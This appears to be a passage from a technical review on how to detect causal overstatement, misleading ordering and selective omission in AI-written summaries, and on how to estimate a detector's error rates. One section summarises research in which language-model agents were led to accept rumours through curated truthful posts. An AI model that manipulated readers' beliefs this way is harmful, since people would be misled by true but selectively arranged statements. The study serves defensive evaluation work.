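All three models still rejected more false claims without the study than with it. Memory may again have helped when they had no study to read. The detailed prompt helped a great deal. Its instructions were to summarise the study's methods and findings, identify whether the claim was causal, and find what the claim had distorted. But because every claim in the set is false, a prompt that only made a model more likely to reject any claim would produce the same improvement.

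Ghafoor and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those of the human fact-checkers. Of the 158 lines of reasoning that GPT-5 gave for its correct verdicts, 19% matched the fact-checker's. Most of the others were also valid, so 82% passed overall. That figure may be too high, because the three tested models judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers checked whether the reasons were faithful to the study. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that a model can write a sound objection that isn't in the answer key.

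### Several premises can complete one argument

The same text often allows more than one reconstruction. In one example from Missci, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits DNA repair, and people concluded that the vaccines do too. A reader could reach that conclusion by failing to distinguish the viral protein from the vaccine's, or by knowing that they differ and assuming that they behave alike. Either error completes the argument, but the two have different labels. Annotators agreed on labels only moderately (0.52 on a scale like kappa's), and pairs of the 2026 models agreed about as well (0.43 to 0.51).

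The phone recommendation also has several possible warrants. Social media may make pupils anxious, phones may keep them awake, or phones may let bullies reach them at home. The five-premise chain above uses only the first, so a defender of the briefing could object that the briefing never gave social media as the reason for limiting phones, particularly if the explicit causal claim were deleted.

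One reply is to look for the weakest premise that suffices. All three routes imply that limiting phone use would reduce anxiety at least a little among the pupils it affects, and the advice needs this claim about the effect but nothing stronger. A checker that added the premise that social media is the main cause of teenage anxiety, for instance, would be attacking a claim that isn't in the briefing. If the survey can't support the weakest premise, it can't support any stronger one that implies it, so the checker doesn't have to decide which route is the right reading.

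Taken literally, this rule yields a premise that only repeats the argument, because the logically weakest premise that completes any argument is "if the evidence is true, so is the conclusion". Here, that would be "if heavy users are more anxious, schools should limit phones". The checker should instead look for the weakest claim about the world that would make the evidence a reason for the advice, and write it as a sentence with a cause and an effect, such as "limiting phone use would reduce anxiety". A defender might say that the advice is only a precaution, which requires only that "limiting phone use might reduce anxiety". That lowers the claim strength from 3 to 2, but the permitted strength is 0, so the premise is still an overstatement.

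### Charitable readings

Philosophers usually recommend reconstructing an argument in its strongest plausible form. A model used as a checker can take this too far by adding evidence that the text never offered. For example, a model trained on research about social media might complete the recommendation with "and randomised trials have found that cutting down helps". The advice would then look much better supported, but the briefing cites one survey and no trials.

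The opposite mistake is to accuse an author of an error they didn't make. Glockner and colleagues point out that someone could have claimed that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 after skimming the study, without knowing that it used cell cultures. That person would have overlooked evidence, but wouldn't have reasoned from cells to people. The team therefore defined the task as finding the premises needed to connect all the study's relevant content to the claim, whatever the claimant was thinking. This definition suits AI-written text because the checker doesn't have to guess a system's intentions.

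A checker should give an ambiguous sentence its most sensible reading, then grade the premise only against the evidence the text cites. If a trial the text doesn't cite supports the premise, the checker can record that separately, so that the district learns that the advice may be sound even though the survey doesn't show it.

### Models that find fallacies everywhere

Missci and MissciPlus contain only false claims, so they can't be used to measure how often a model objects to a sound argument. Glockner and colleagues tested this on a small scale by adding 100 true claims and changing their prompt so that a model could answer that there was no fallacy. Llama 3 found fallacies in 88% of the false claims and 78% of the true ones, and GPT-3.5 found them in 85% and 92%, respectively. If 20 of every 100 briefings contained a fallacy, and Llama 3 had the same error rates on them, it would flag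 about 80, and only 22% of those flags would be right, compared with 20% if it flagged every briefing.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same tendency. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested nine models on sentences with and without logical fallacies. All nine caught almost every fallacy but often found one in a sound sentence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to overanalyse and apply overly strict criteria.

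How well a model appears to detect fallacies depends on which sound arguments it is tested on. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, examined four benchmarks and found almost no sound arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. They generated some with an automated pipeline, along with control arguments that differed only in scheme. One model flagged 16.6% of the sound arguments in an existing benchmark, CoCoLoFa, as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new sound arguments that shared a fallacy's scheme. The model had largely learned to recognise the scheme rather than judge whether an argument used it correctly.

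For causal claims, a matched control would be an argument from correlation to cause for which the critical questions have good answers. The district's invented coin-toss trial could supply one if the school capped phone use instead of social media: "Pupils with the cap reported less anxiety than pupils without it. Schools should limit phone use to reduce anxiety." The recommendation is the same as the briefing's, but the evidence bears directly on the weakest premise. A model that flags both texts is only detecting the move from a difference between groups to advice.

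The prompt can also tell the model to check whether the argument has a flaw before naming one. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, improved fallacy detection by having a model consider counterarguments, explanations and the goal of an argument before classifying it. Walton's questions could serve the same purpose for causal claims. The model would answer each question from the source, quoting a passage where there is one, or say that the source doesn't address it. It would report an unsupported premise only if a question that matters to the conclusion had no good answer.

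Some controls should be arguments that need no causal premise. For example, a school nurse who invites heavy social media users to a wellbeing check relies only on the association between heavy use and anxiety. If the model responds that the nurse assumes social media causes anxiety, it has added a premise the argument doesn't need.

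## Checking what the order and selection of true statements imply

The first three sentences of the briefing contain no argument to reconstruct, but together they suggest that late nights on social media make pupils anxious. A checker has to consider the sentences together to catch this.

### Why the supported share stays the same

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a version of statement-by-statement checking that later work still follows. A program splits a text into "atomic facts", which each convey one piece of information, checks them against a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and reports the supported share:

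FActScore = (number of facts the source supports) / (number of facts in the text).

The method does its intended job well. Human annotators checked ChatGPT-written biographies, each containing about 35 facts, and found that the source supported 58% of those facts. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score.

Suppose the program splits the briefing's first three sentences into four facts: most pupils opened an account before the age of 12, half spend more than three hours a day on social media, much of that time is after 10 p.m., and these pupils are slightly more anxious. The survey supports all four, so the score is 100%. Putting the facts in a different order wouldn't change the score, because the program only counts how many are supported.

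The score also stays at 100% whether or not the briefing includes the finding about bullying (5/5 with it, 4/4 without). Leaving out an accurate caveat changes the score only if the text also contains an error. If the source supports 9 of 10 facts, the score is 90%, and cutting one accurate caveat lowers it to 8/9, or 89%. Cutting an accurate remark about the day of the survey would lower it by the same amount, because every fact has equal weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also weights facts equally.

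Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems, warning that the score may not suit texts with intentional or implicit deception and that it ignores what a text leaves out. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England. It explains that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother took the throne, but not how she later became queen.

Human fact-checkers take omissions into account. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) lists the definitions used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. A "half true" statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A "mostly false" statement has an element of truth but omits critical facts that would give a different impression.

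Splitting a sentence into separate claims can even remove a causal link that the sentence states. *Beware of deception* (2023) includes a television advert in which the Florida Democratic Party said that Rick Scott, then the state's governor, cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it half true, partly because the causal relationship was "murkier than the ad lets on". A program that split the sentence into "Scott cut education" and "Scott gave corporations tax breaks" would lose the words "to pay for" and so would not check the causal link.

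A better splitting procedure can fix this. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a model splits each answer into claims, then restores any temporal, causal or comparative relation that the split removed, and adds presuppositions. This procedure could turn the advert's "to pay for" into a separate claim. The briefing's first three sentences are harder because they contain no causal phrase to restore. The model would have to write a causal claim that isn't in the text, and it might write a different one each time.

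### Events in a misleading order

MontageLie, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether checkers notice when true statements are in a misleading order. Its creators took 1,303 source texts and rebuilt summaries of them so that every statement remained true but the order of events suggested a different story. The summaries have four difficulty levels, which depend on the share of inverted pairs, meaning pairs of events that appear in the opposite order from the source. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

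share inverted = (number of inverted pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Here are four invented events in their true order:

1. Classmates start bullying Sam.
2. Sam becomes anxious.
3. Sam opens a social media account.
4. Sam starts staying up late online.

Four events make six pairs. Retelling them in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 inverts four pairs (3 before 1, 3 before 2, 4 before 1 and 4 before 2), or 67%, and suggests that social media led to the bullying and the anxiety. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 inverts only one pair (17%), but it puts the social media account before the anxiety and so makes social media a possible cause of it. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 also inverts one pair, but it doesn't change the implied cause of the anxiety. The share of inverted pairs therefore doesn't measure how much the causal story changed.

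The benchmark scores each checker by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker scores 100 and a coin toss scores 50. FActScore scored 50.45, almost exactly what one would expect from its formula. The best checker scored 64.23, even though the test included language models that judged a whole summary at once.

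The same team built DoveScore, which verifies individual facts and also checks whether events appear in an order consistent with the source. It did more than 8% better than earlier methods that check facts separately. Even if it improved on the best score of 64.23 by that much, it would score only about 70 and would still often rate a misleading summary above an accurate one.

MontageLie's source texts are stories and television plots, where events have a definite order that a summary normally follows. An analytical report may put its most important finding first, or name an outcome before discussing its possible causes, without misleading anyone about the order of events. An order checker could wrongly flag such a report. It could also pass the briefing's first three sentences, although the story they suggest is unsupported. The first two are in chronological order, since pupils opened their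 accounts before they reached their current hours of use. The survey doesn't record whether heavy use or anxiety came first, so the checker would have nothing to compare with the third.

### Newer models as readers

More recent models also accept conclusions that true statements only suggest. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of accurate posts about six news events. Each set suggested one of 1,090 rumours, but no single post established it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

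In one case, the posts said a police officer was there at the start of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim. In another, it took a count of 13 people as the number of hostages in a café. These errors concern timing and numbers, so the study measures unsupported inference in general rather than causal inference specifically. The researchers also chose the posts to mislead, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary AI summaries mislead.

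Additional review made little difference. A majority vote across five runs of a model accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the posts along with all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five runs had read the same posts and tended to make the same inference, so their agreement added no evidence.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a program that labels each post by its relation to the rumour. A post may establish the rumour, if accurate, or only make it plausible. The program flags a set of posts if the set strongly promotes a rumour but no post establishes it. It flagged 91% of the misleading sets and 4% of ordinary chronological reports on the same events. Giving four models the program's assessment improved the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

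The rule would be too strict for causal analysis because it requires a single post to establish the conclusion, and causal evidence usually has several parts. "A coin toss decided which pupils had a cap" and "the capped pupils were less anxious" support a causal conclusion only together. The rule was also too strict in Hu and colleagues' controls, which arranged posts in the same persuasive way around claims that were not rumours. The program found an establishing post in only 39% of those sets. A checker for analysis should keep the distinction between establishing a conclusion and suggesting it, but apply it to groups of statements.

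### Selection, emphasis and tone

Researchers use "framing" for much more than causes. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (García-Corral, 2025) quotes an influential 1993 definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, in which frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgements and suggest remedies. The invented briefing does three of these, presenting anxiety as the problem, social media as the cause and a limit on phones as the remedy. Causal framing is the part of Entman's definition about diagnosing causes, though the remedy usually depends on that diagnosis.

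Three recent studies measure how summaries and discussions select from their sources. None measures causal framing directly, but each uses a method that a checker could adapt.

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, studied how emphasis changes as climate findings are summarised and reported. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a detailed Technical Summary and a shorter Summary for Policymakers, which newspapers then cover. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from these stages, covering six rounds of reports and ten American and British news outlets. In both the Summary for Policymakers and the news coverage, claims moved towards the severe end of the source's findings but stayed within the range that the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasising the larger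 figures in a range. Dropping expressions of uncertainty contributed less, and picking worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing.

In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke describes how three models graded each pair from −2 to +2. The average shift from the Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers was 4% to 13% of the largest possible upward shift, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. News coverage added another 5% to 9%. Pielke, a critic of the IPCC, reads these results as evidence of bias.

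Across the IPCC's scenarios, sea level is projected to rise by 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100. "Seas could rise by more than a metre by 2100" is true, but a reader who sees only that sentence won't learn that the range starts at 0.28 metres. A checker that examines statements individually would miss this omission. Whether it is a fault depends on the use, since someone designing a sea wall may need the upper figure most. The sentence exaggerates the likely size of an effect without misrepresenting its cause.

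In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied omission. They split the background to a disputed question into atomic facts and had GPT-5 mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets the issue, weighs the trade-offs or answers the question. They divided the facts among several copies of a model, which discussed the question for three rounds. The table shows the share of critical facts that no longer appeared in any copy's answer. The ranges cover three ways of connecting the copies.

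| Model | Moral disputes | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54–65% | 68–73% |
| Gemini 3 | about 23% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22–23% | 28–30% |

The models kept critical facts more often than other facts, so the losses were not random. But a high loss isn't necessarily a distortion, because a short answer has to leave most things out. A lost fact matters for causal framing when it points to another explanation, as the bullying figures in the invented survey do. Those figures would count as critical, but so might a fact about the cost of a phone limit, which has no bearing on what causes anxiety. People also disagree about which facts are critical. Three annotators who checked the labels had an agreement score of 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they judged whether an answer took its assigned side.

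Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes the measure. A model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference counted as a change in framing. Among the four models in that version, most changes were to or from neutral, and at most 4% of review summaries switched between positive and negative.

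UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test of how such changes affect readers. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point difference shows the effect a rare reversal can have rather than the effect of a typical summary. The models were also mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5.

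Tone and causal claims can change independently. "Social media use raises anxiety" and "heavy users are more anxious" are both negative, so a sentiment classifier would not distinguish them, but only the first makes a causal claim. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political tweets, codes each tweet separately for tone and for whether it links a political actor's action to an outcome. Tweets that make such a link are labeled "blame" if negative and "credit" if positive.

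The San Diego study also measured how often summaries gave extra weight to the early part of the source, which is more relevant to causal framing. This happened in 10.12% of cases. The earlier version of the study counts a case when the summary is clearly more similar to the first third of the source than to the middle third. Survey reports often put their limitations near the end, so a summariser that favours the beginning could drop the caveats and keep the headline association.

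### Comparing two causal graphs

A causal graph represents variables as points and causal links as arrows. García-Corral uses causal graphs to study how news outlets assign causes. In "The mayor's policies led to increased housing costs", an arrow runs from the policies to the costs. Eight research assistants marked causes and effects in 1,238 headlines about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and García-Corral used the marked headlines to train two BERT models. On headlines set aside for testing, the first model was right 83% of the time about whether a headline made a causal claim. The second found the words for the cause and the effect with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94, counting a prediction only if it matched the human marking exactly.

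Applying the method to 4,993 headlines from Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN showed that Russia appeared more often among the causes than the effects at all three outlets. Palestine appeared mainly among the effects at Al Jazeera, but there was no clear pattern at the BBC or CNN. Such a comparison shows how outlets differ but does not establish which one is right.

The method covers only causes and effects that a single sentence states explicitly, so it should return an empty graph for the briefing's first three sentences. *Blameocracy* also counts a tweet as causal when it blames a politician for an outcome without naming the action responsible, but the tweet still has to connect the politician to the outcome. A checker needs readers to identify links that a text only suggests.

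No study here has tested a complete procedure for analytical text, but the following steps combine the parts that researchers have tested separately.

1. **Draw the inferred graph.** Several readers see only the text. Each draws an arrow for every causal link that the text led them to believe, and notes which sentences suggested it.
2. **Draw the supported graph.** A different person sees only the sources. This person draws an arrow where the evidence permits a causal claim and a plain line where it permits only an association, and writes the permitted strength beside each.
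3. **Match the variables.** "Time online" and "hours of social media" may be the same variable, but "phone use" and "social media use" are not.
4. **List the differences.** An added link is an arrow in the inferred graph that the sources don't support. A reversed link has an arrow in both graphs, but in opposite directions. A missing link appears only in the supported graph.

For the briefing's first three sentences, the result might be:

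| Link | Inferred by readers | Supported by the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early account → heavy use | Yes | No, the report doesn't compare the two | Added |
| Heavy use → lost sleep | Yes | No, the survey didn't ask about sleep | Added |
| Lost sleep → anxiety | Yes | No, for the same reason | Added |
| Heavy use — anxiety | Yes, as the result of lost sleep | Yes, as an association | Kept |
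| Bullying — heavy use | No | Yes, as an association | Missing |

Readers connect late nights with anxiety by assuming lost sleep, which is in neither the briefing nor the survey. The checker therefore can't take its list of variables from the text alone.

The table has no reversed links because the survey doesn't support an arrow in either direction. Suppose a well-designed study had instead shown that anxious pupils later increased their social media use. A briefing that suggested social media use made pupils anxious would have reversed the link. The checker should count this once, as a reversal, and not again as one added and one missing link.

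An added link is always worth reporting. Because every summary leaves out most of its source, a missing link is worth reporting only if it could help explain a link that readers did infer. A missing link to bullying qualifies because bullying is a possible confounder, but a missing link between heavy use and owning a newer phone probably doesn't.

To find out what leads readers to add a link, the checker can edit the text and ask new readers to draw the graph again. The first edit is to shuffle the sentences. *VisualMontage* (2026) tests models including GPT-6 on sequences of authentic images and measures how much more often they accept a false conclusion when the images are in the misleading order than when they are in random order. The checker can make the same comparison with sentences. If 60% of readers infer that social media causes anxiety from the original order and 35% do so from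 shuffled versions, the order accounts for 25 percentage points.

The second edit restores what the text omitted, such as the bullying figures. A multiple-choice experiment suggests that this can have a large effect. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models read true statements that didn't apply to the question but pointed to a wrong answer. Adding the statement that did answer the question almost removed the effect of the misleading statements. Without it, models often chose the wrong answer even when they could recognise, if asked separately, that the misleading statement didn't apply.

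The third edit removes one sentence at a time. Hu and colleagues found that deleting the post that was most persuasive when shown alone reversed a model's acceptance of a rumour in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a randomly chosen post. Deletion identifies the sentence responsible for an inference, but the supported graph is still needed to check whether the inference is justified. In Hu and colleagues' controlled tests, sound evidence and misleading hints affected models in similar ways.

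### When readers infer different links

Readers can draw different causal graphs from the same three sentences. One may infer that lost sleep causes the anxiety, another that comparison with other people online does, and a third may infer no cause. Readers will probably disagree often, because even Haber's trained reviewers often disagreed about single sentences.

Some of the disagreement is only about the intermediate steps. The first two readers, for example, both believe that social media raises anxiety. A checker can reduce the disagreement by comparing the graphs twice, first with every intermediate step and then with only the endpoints. If most readers agree on the endpoints, the text suggests that link even though they explain it differently.

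The checker should report the share of readers who inferred each link, not a single verdict. A link that 9 in 10 readers infer works almost like an explicit claim, while one that 1 in 10 infer may come from those readers' own beliefs. If the checker uses a cut-off to decide which links count as implied, it should set it in advance. Small panels leave a lot of uncertainty. If 7 of 10 readers infer a link, the share among similar readers could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

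Prior beliefs complicate the count. Many parents already think social media makes teenagers anxious, and would draw that arrow even after reading a neutral text. A comparison group partly solves this. Hu and colleagues measured how far each post moved a model's belief from its baseline with no posts to read. Similarly, a checker can give some readers only the title and topic. If 50% of them draw the arrow, and 70% of those who read the briefing do, the briefing adds 20 percentage points. The district may still want to know about the other 50, because a careful briefing could have corrected a belief that its evidence didn't support.

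A judge model can replace human readers when there are thousands of texts, but it tends to infer causation and may draw causal arrows that few people would. *Lying with Truths* (2026) reviews studies in which models confidently claimed that one event caused another merely because it came first. Running the judge five times will mostly repeat the same errors. Before relying on it, the checker should compare the judge's graphs with those of human readers on a sample of texts from the same source.

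The prompt must also separate two questions. The first, "What would a reader conclude from this text?", is about the inferred graph, and a model that jumps to causal conclusions may answer it fairly well. The second, "Do the sources establish that conclusion?", is about the supported graph, where the same habit produces errors. The judge should answer them in separate conversations, seeing only the briefing in the first and only the survey report in the second.

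## Testing a detector and estimating an error rate

Every detector misses some overstated claims and flags some sound ones, so the share of claims it flags is not the share that are overstated. Measuring both kinds of mistake requires labels from people. The first steps, in order, are to write the coding rules, sample the texts, have people grade them without knowing which AI system wrote them, and measure how well the graders agree. Comparing the detector with their grades is worthwhile only after these steps.

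### Grading a reference sample

The coding rules have to settle borderline cases, such as whether "can raise" has a claim strength of 2 or 3, and a trial run on spare texts usually turns up more of them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests judge models on pairs of sentences that differ in how much they claim, had no rule for one boundary, and one annotator consistently read it differently from the others. The researchers wrote the missing rule afterwards, but they reported the affected kinds of edit as not measurable instead of relabelling them. They also had annotators quote the exact words that went beyond the evidence, which makes a disputed label much easier to review.

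Claim strength and permitted strength should have different graders, because someone who knows that the source is a one-day survey may read more into "linked to" than someone who sees only the sentence.

Two graders will often agree by luck, especially if most claims are sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 200 claims as overstated. They agree on 11 of those and on 171 sound claims, so pₒ = 182/200 = 0.91. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.50, which is only moderate. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, report almost the same kappa, 0.482, for two annotators who agreed on just 66.5% of items. Their three labels were more evenly used, so chance agreement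 was only about 35%.

Careful graders can still disagree when a text is hard to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Dropping the disputed texts would therefore remove the hard cases and make a detector look better than it is.

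### When the reference labels are wrong

Two graders can also agree on the wrong answer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of expert labels directly. PhD-level specialists checked claims in deep-research reports (long AI-written syntheses of sources found by search) on questions from their own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid some with known answers. They had either planted an error in a genuine sentence or picked a narrow claim that its citation clearly supported.

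Of these 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so rejecting all of them would have scored 84%. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% correctly, so they must have accepted many false claims.

The team then revised the labels over three more rounds. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims and had to give a rationale and evidence wherever its verdict differed from the current label. The expert compared the two rationales and kept or changed the label. The agents got stronger each round, but the experts didn't know how good the agents were. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit and 90.9% after the third. The team calls the procedure Audit-then-Score because experts settle the disputes a detector raises before anyone scores the detector.

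In the first audit, experts corrected 22.4% of the labels, all in cases where the agent was right. In another 11.2% of cases, the expert and the agent were both wrong, and no expert caught these errors on the second look. This is a particular worry for causal claims, because if an expert and an agent both read an association as an effect, auditing will leave the error in place.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can also tune the labels to the agents' style of reasoning. Their own detector was the agent in two of the rounds. It later scored 83.4% against the final labels, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. Some of that lead may come from the detector having helped shape the labels.

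The resulting test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. Of the claims that were not planted errors, 27.0% were unsupported. This figure is not an error rate for deep-research reports in general, because the sampling favoured important claims and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. It also covers every kind of error, not just causal ones. "Causal projection", one of 22 error types in the team's list, means claiming causality from correlation or reversing cause and effect. The team's example is "Retrieval reduces hallucination" when the data are only observational.

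### Controls for the test set

A test needs sound causal claims as well as overstated ones. For example, the invented trial that assigned a social media cap by coin toss can be paired with a survey in which some parents had already set the same cap. Both studies find less anxiety among pupils with the cap. Attaching the same two sentences, one causal and one correlational, to each study gives four test items, and the detector should flag only the causal sentence about the survey.

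| Sentence | Source: survey | Source: trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with the cap were less anxious. | Pass | Pass |
| The cap made pupils less anxious. | Flag | Pass |

A detector that flags all causal wording would flag the whole bottom row, and one that flags anything from a survey would flag the whole left column. A detector that never flags anything would get three of the four items right, so it is better to count the sets with all four right.

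The two sentences should differ only in causal wording, but one of DeepFact's planted errors makes other changes too. In the original sentence, perseverance was "among the factors associated with better listening scores" for 245 language learners. In the altered version, it was the primary factor determining the scores, and motivation and age had little influence. A detector could flag the altered version because of the claim about motivation and age, even if it missed the change from "associated with" to "determining".

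People should decide which sentence of a pair claims too much. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that if a model decides, a judge that makes the same mistakes as that model will be scored as correct when both are wrong.

Planted overstatements take little work to label, because the person who plants one already knows the answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a design worth borrowing. It uses one clean copy of each scientific paper to count false alarms, and three copies with errors that range from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contains only about four errors, so that it resembles a real paper.

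Planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) planted 480 errors in correct answers to database questions. Checks that relied on a judge model held back 70% to 90% of the errors planted for them, but the full system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. The system had also held back at least a third of the answers before anyone planted errors in them, so some of the apparent catches were not responses to the planted errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) likewise found a substantial gap between GPT-5.4's results on artificial errors and on 147 errors from published corrections. A test should report results for natural and planted overstatements separately.

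Collecting naturally occurring overstated claims takes a lot of grading. If 5% of claims are overstated, a random sample of 200 contains about ten. A detector that finds eight of those ten might find anywhere from 44% to 97% of overstated claims in the long run.

### Measuring each grade

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector finds. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Each grade on the four-step scale has its own sensitivity, specificity and precision, calculated by treating that grade as the case and the other three as non-cases. The example below is an invented test on 200 sentences.

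| Human grade | Detector: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (80 sentences) | 74 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| 1 (60 sentences) | 2 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 90% | 93% | 84% |
| 2 (20 sentences) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 97% | 63% |
| 3 (40 sentences) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 34 | 85% | 95% | 81% |

The detector matches the human grade on 86% of the sentences but recognises only half of the hedged causal claims. The effect of a mistake also depends on whether the grade is too low or too high. If all 20 hedged claims came from surveys with a permitted strength of 1, the checker would miss the six that the detector graded 1, treating them as associations. It would still flag the four graded 3, but would exaggerate how far they overstate the evidence.

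A good kappa doesn't rule out similar problems. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four labels for what a model does with its claim after a user disagrees. The judge model agreed with a human expert about as well (κ = 0.52) as two experts agreed with each other (0.54). But where both experts had chosen the same label, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. With the four labels merged into two, it matched 85.2% of the time. Similarly, a detector of causal claims may be usable for telling causal from non-causal wording but not for separating grade 2 from grade 3.

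The final decision, overstated or not, depends on the permitted strength as well, so it needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose a detector of overstatements has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5% of claims are overstated. Among 2,000 claims, 100 are overstated, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 sound claims. That makes 175 flags, so the measured rate of overstatement is 8.75% instead of 5%, and only 46% of the flags are correct. Although the detector is fairly accurate, false alarms outnumber correct flags because sound claims are so much more common than overstated ones.

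In general, if π is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the measured rate is

m = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

The first term counts the overstatements the detector finds and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. If the same detector flags 30% of the claims in another collection, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. This time the detector undercounts, because it misses more overstatements than it wrongly flags. Its two errors cancel when 20% of the claims are overstated.

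The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would appear even if every claim were sound. The denominator is the gap between how often the detector flags overstated claims and how often it flags sound ones. If the gap is zero, the flags carry no information and the formula is undefined. A small gap magnifies every error in the inputs.

Those three inputs are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all of them. If the 30% comes from 1,000 claims, and the sensitivity and specificity each come from 100 claims graded by people, the paper's variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 40%. The paper also works out how to divide the human grading between sound and overstated claims. At a true rate of 5%, this detector needs about five sound claims for every overstated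 one, because most of the uncertainty is in the false-alarm rate.

Lee and colleagues extend the method to several grades by replacing the two figures with a table of how often each true grade receives each label. In their simulation of 1,000 papers on a six-step review scale, 250 truly belonged in "weak accept". The raw labels put 312 there, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Each rare grade needs enough human-graded examples, or the correction becomes unstable.

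If a detector flags nothing, no formula can recover the true error rate from its output alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no errors in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, for a measured error rate of 0%. Without human labels, that figure doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

### When the text changes

The correction still works if the new texts contain more or fewer overstatements than the ones used for testing. It fails if the detector's sensitivity or specificity is different on the new texts. Suppose a team tests the detector above on press releases and then runs it on AI briefings, which give more advice. The detector wrongly flags some of the sound advice, so its specificity falls to 0.80. If 15% of the briefings' claims are overstated, the detector flags 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 29% of them all. Correcting with the specificity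 measured on press releases gives 32%, which is more than twice the true rate and further from it than the uncorrected 29%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting two models' scores with one shared sensitivity and specificity can increase the error. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but a judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing.

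Another way to correct the rate starts with a human-graded sample of the new texts. In the simplest version, the corrected rate is the human rate in that sample, plus the detector's rate on all the texts, minus the detector's rate on the sample. If people find 20% of the sample overstated, and the detector flags 24% of the sample and 26% of all the texts, the corrected rate is 22%.

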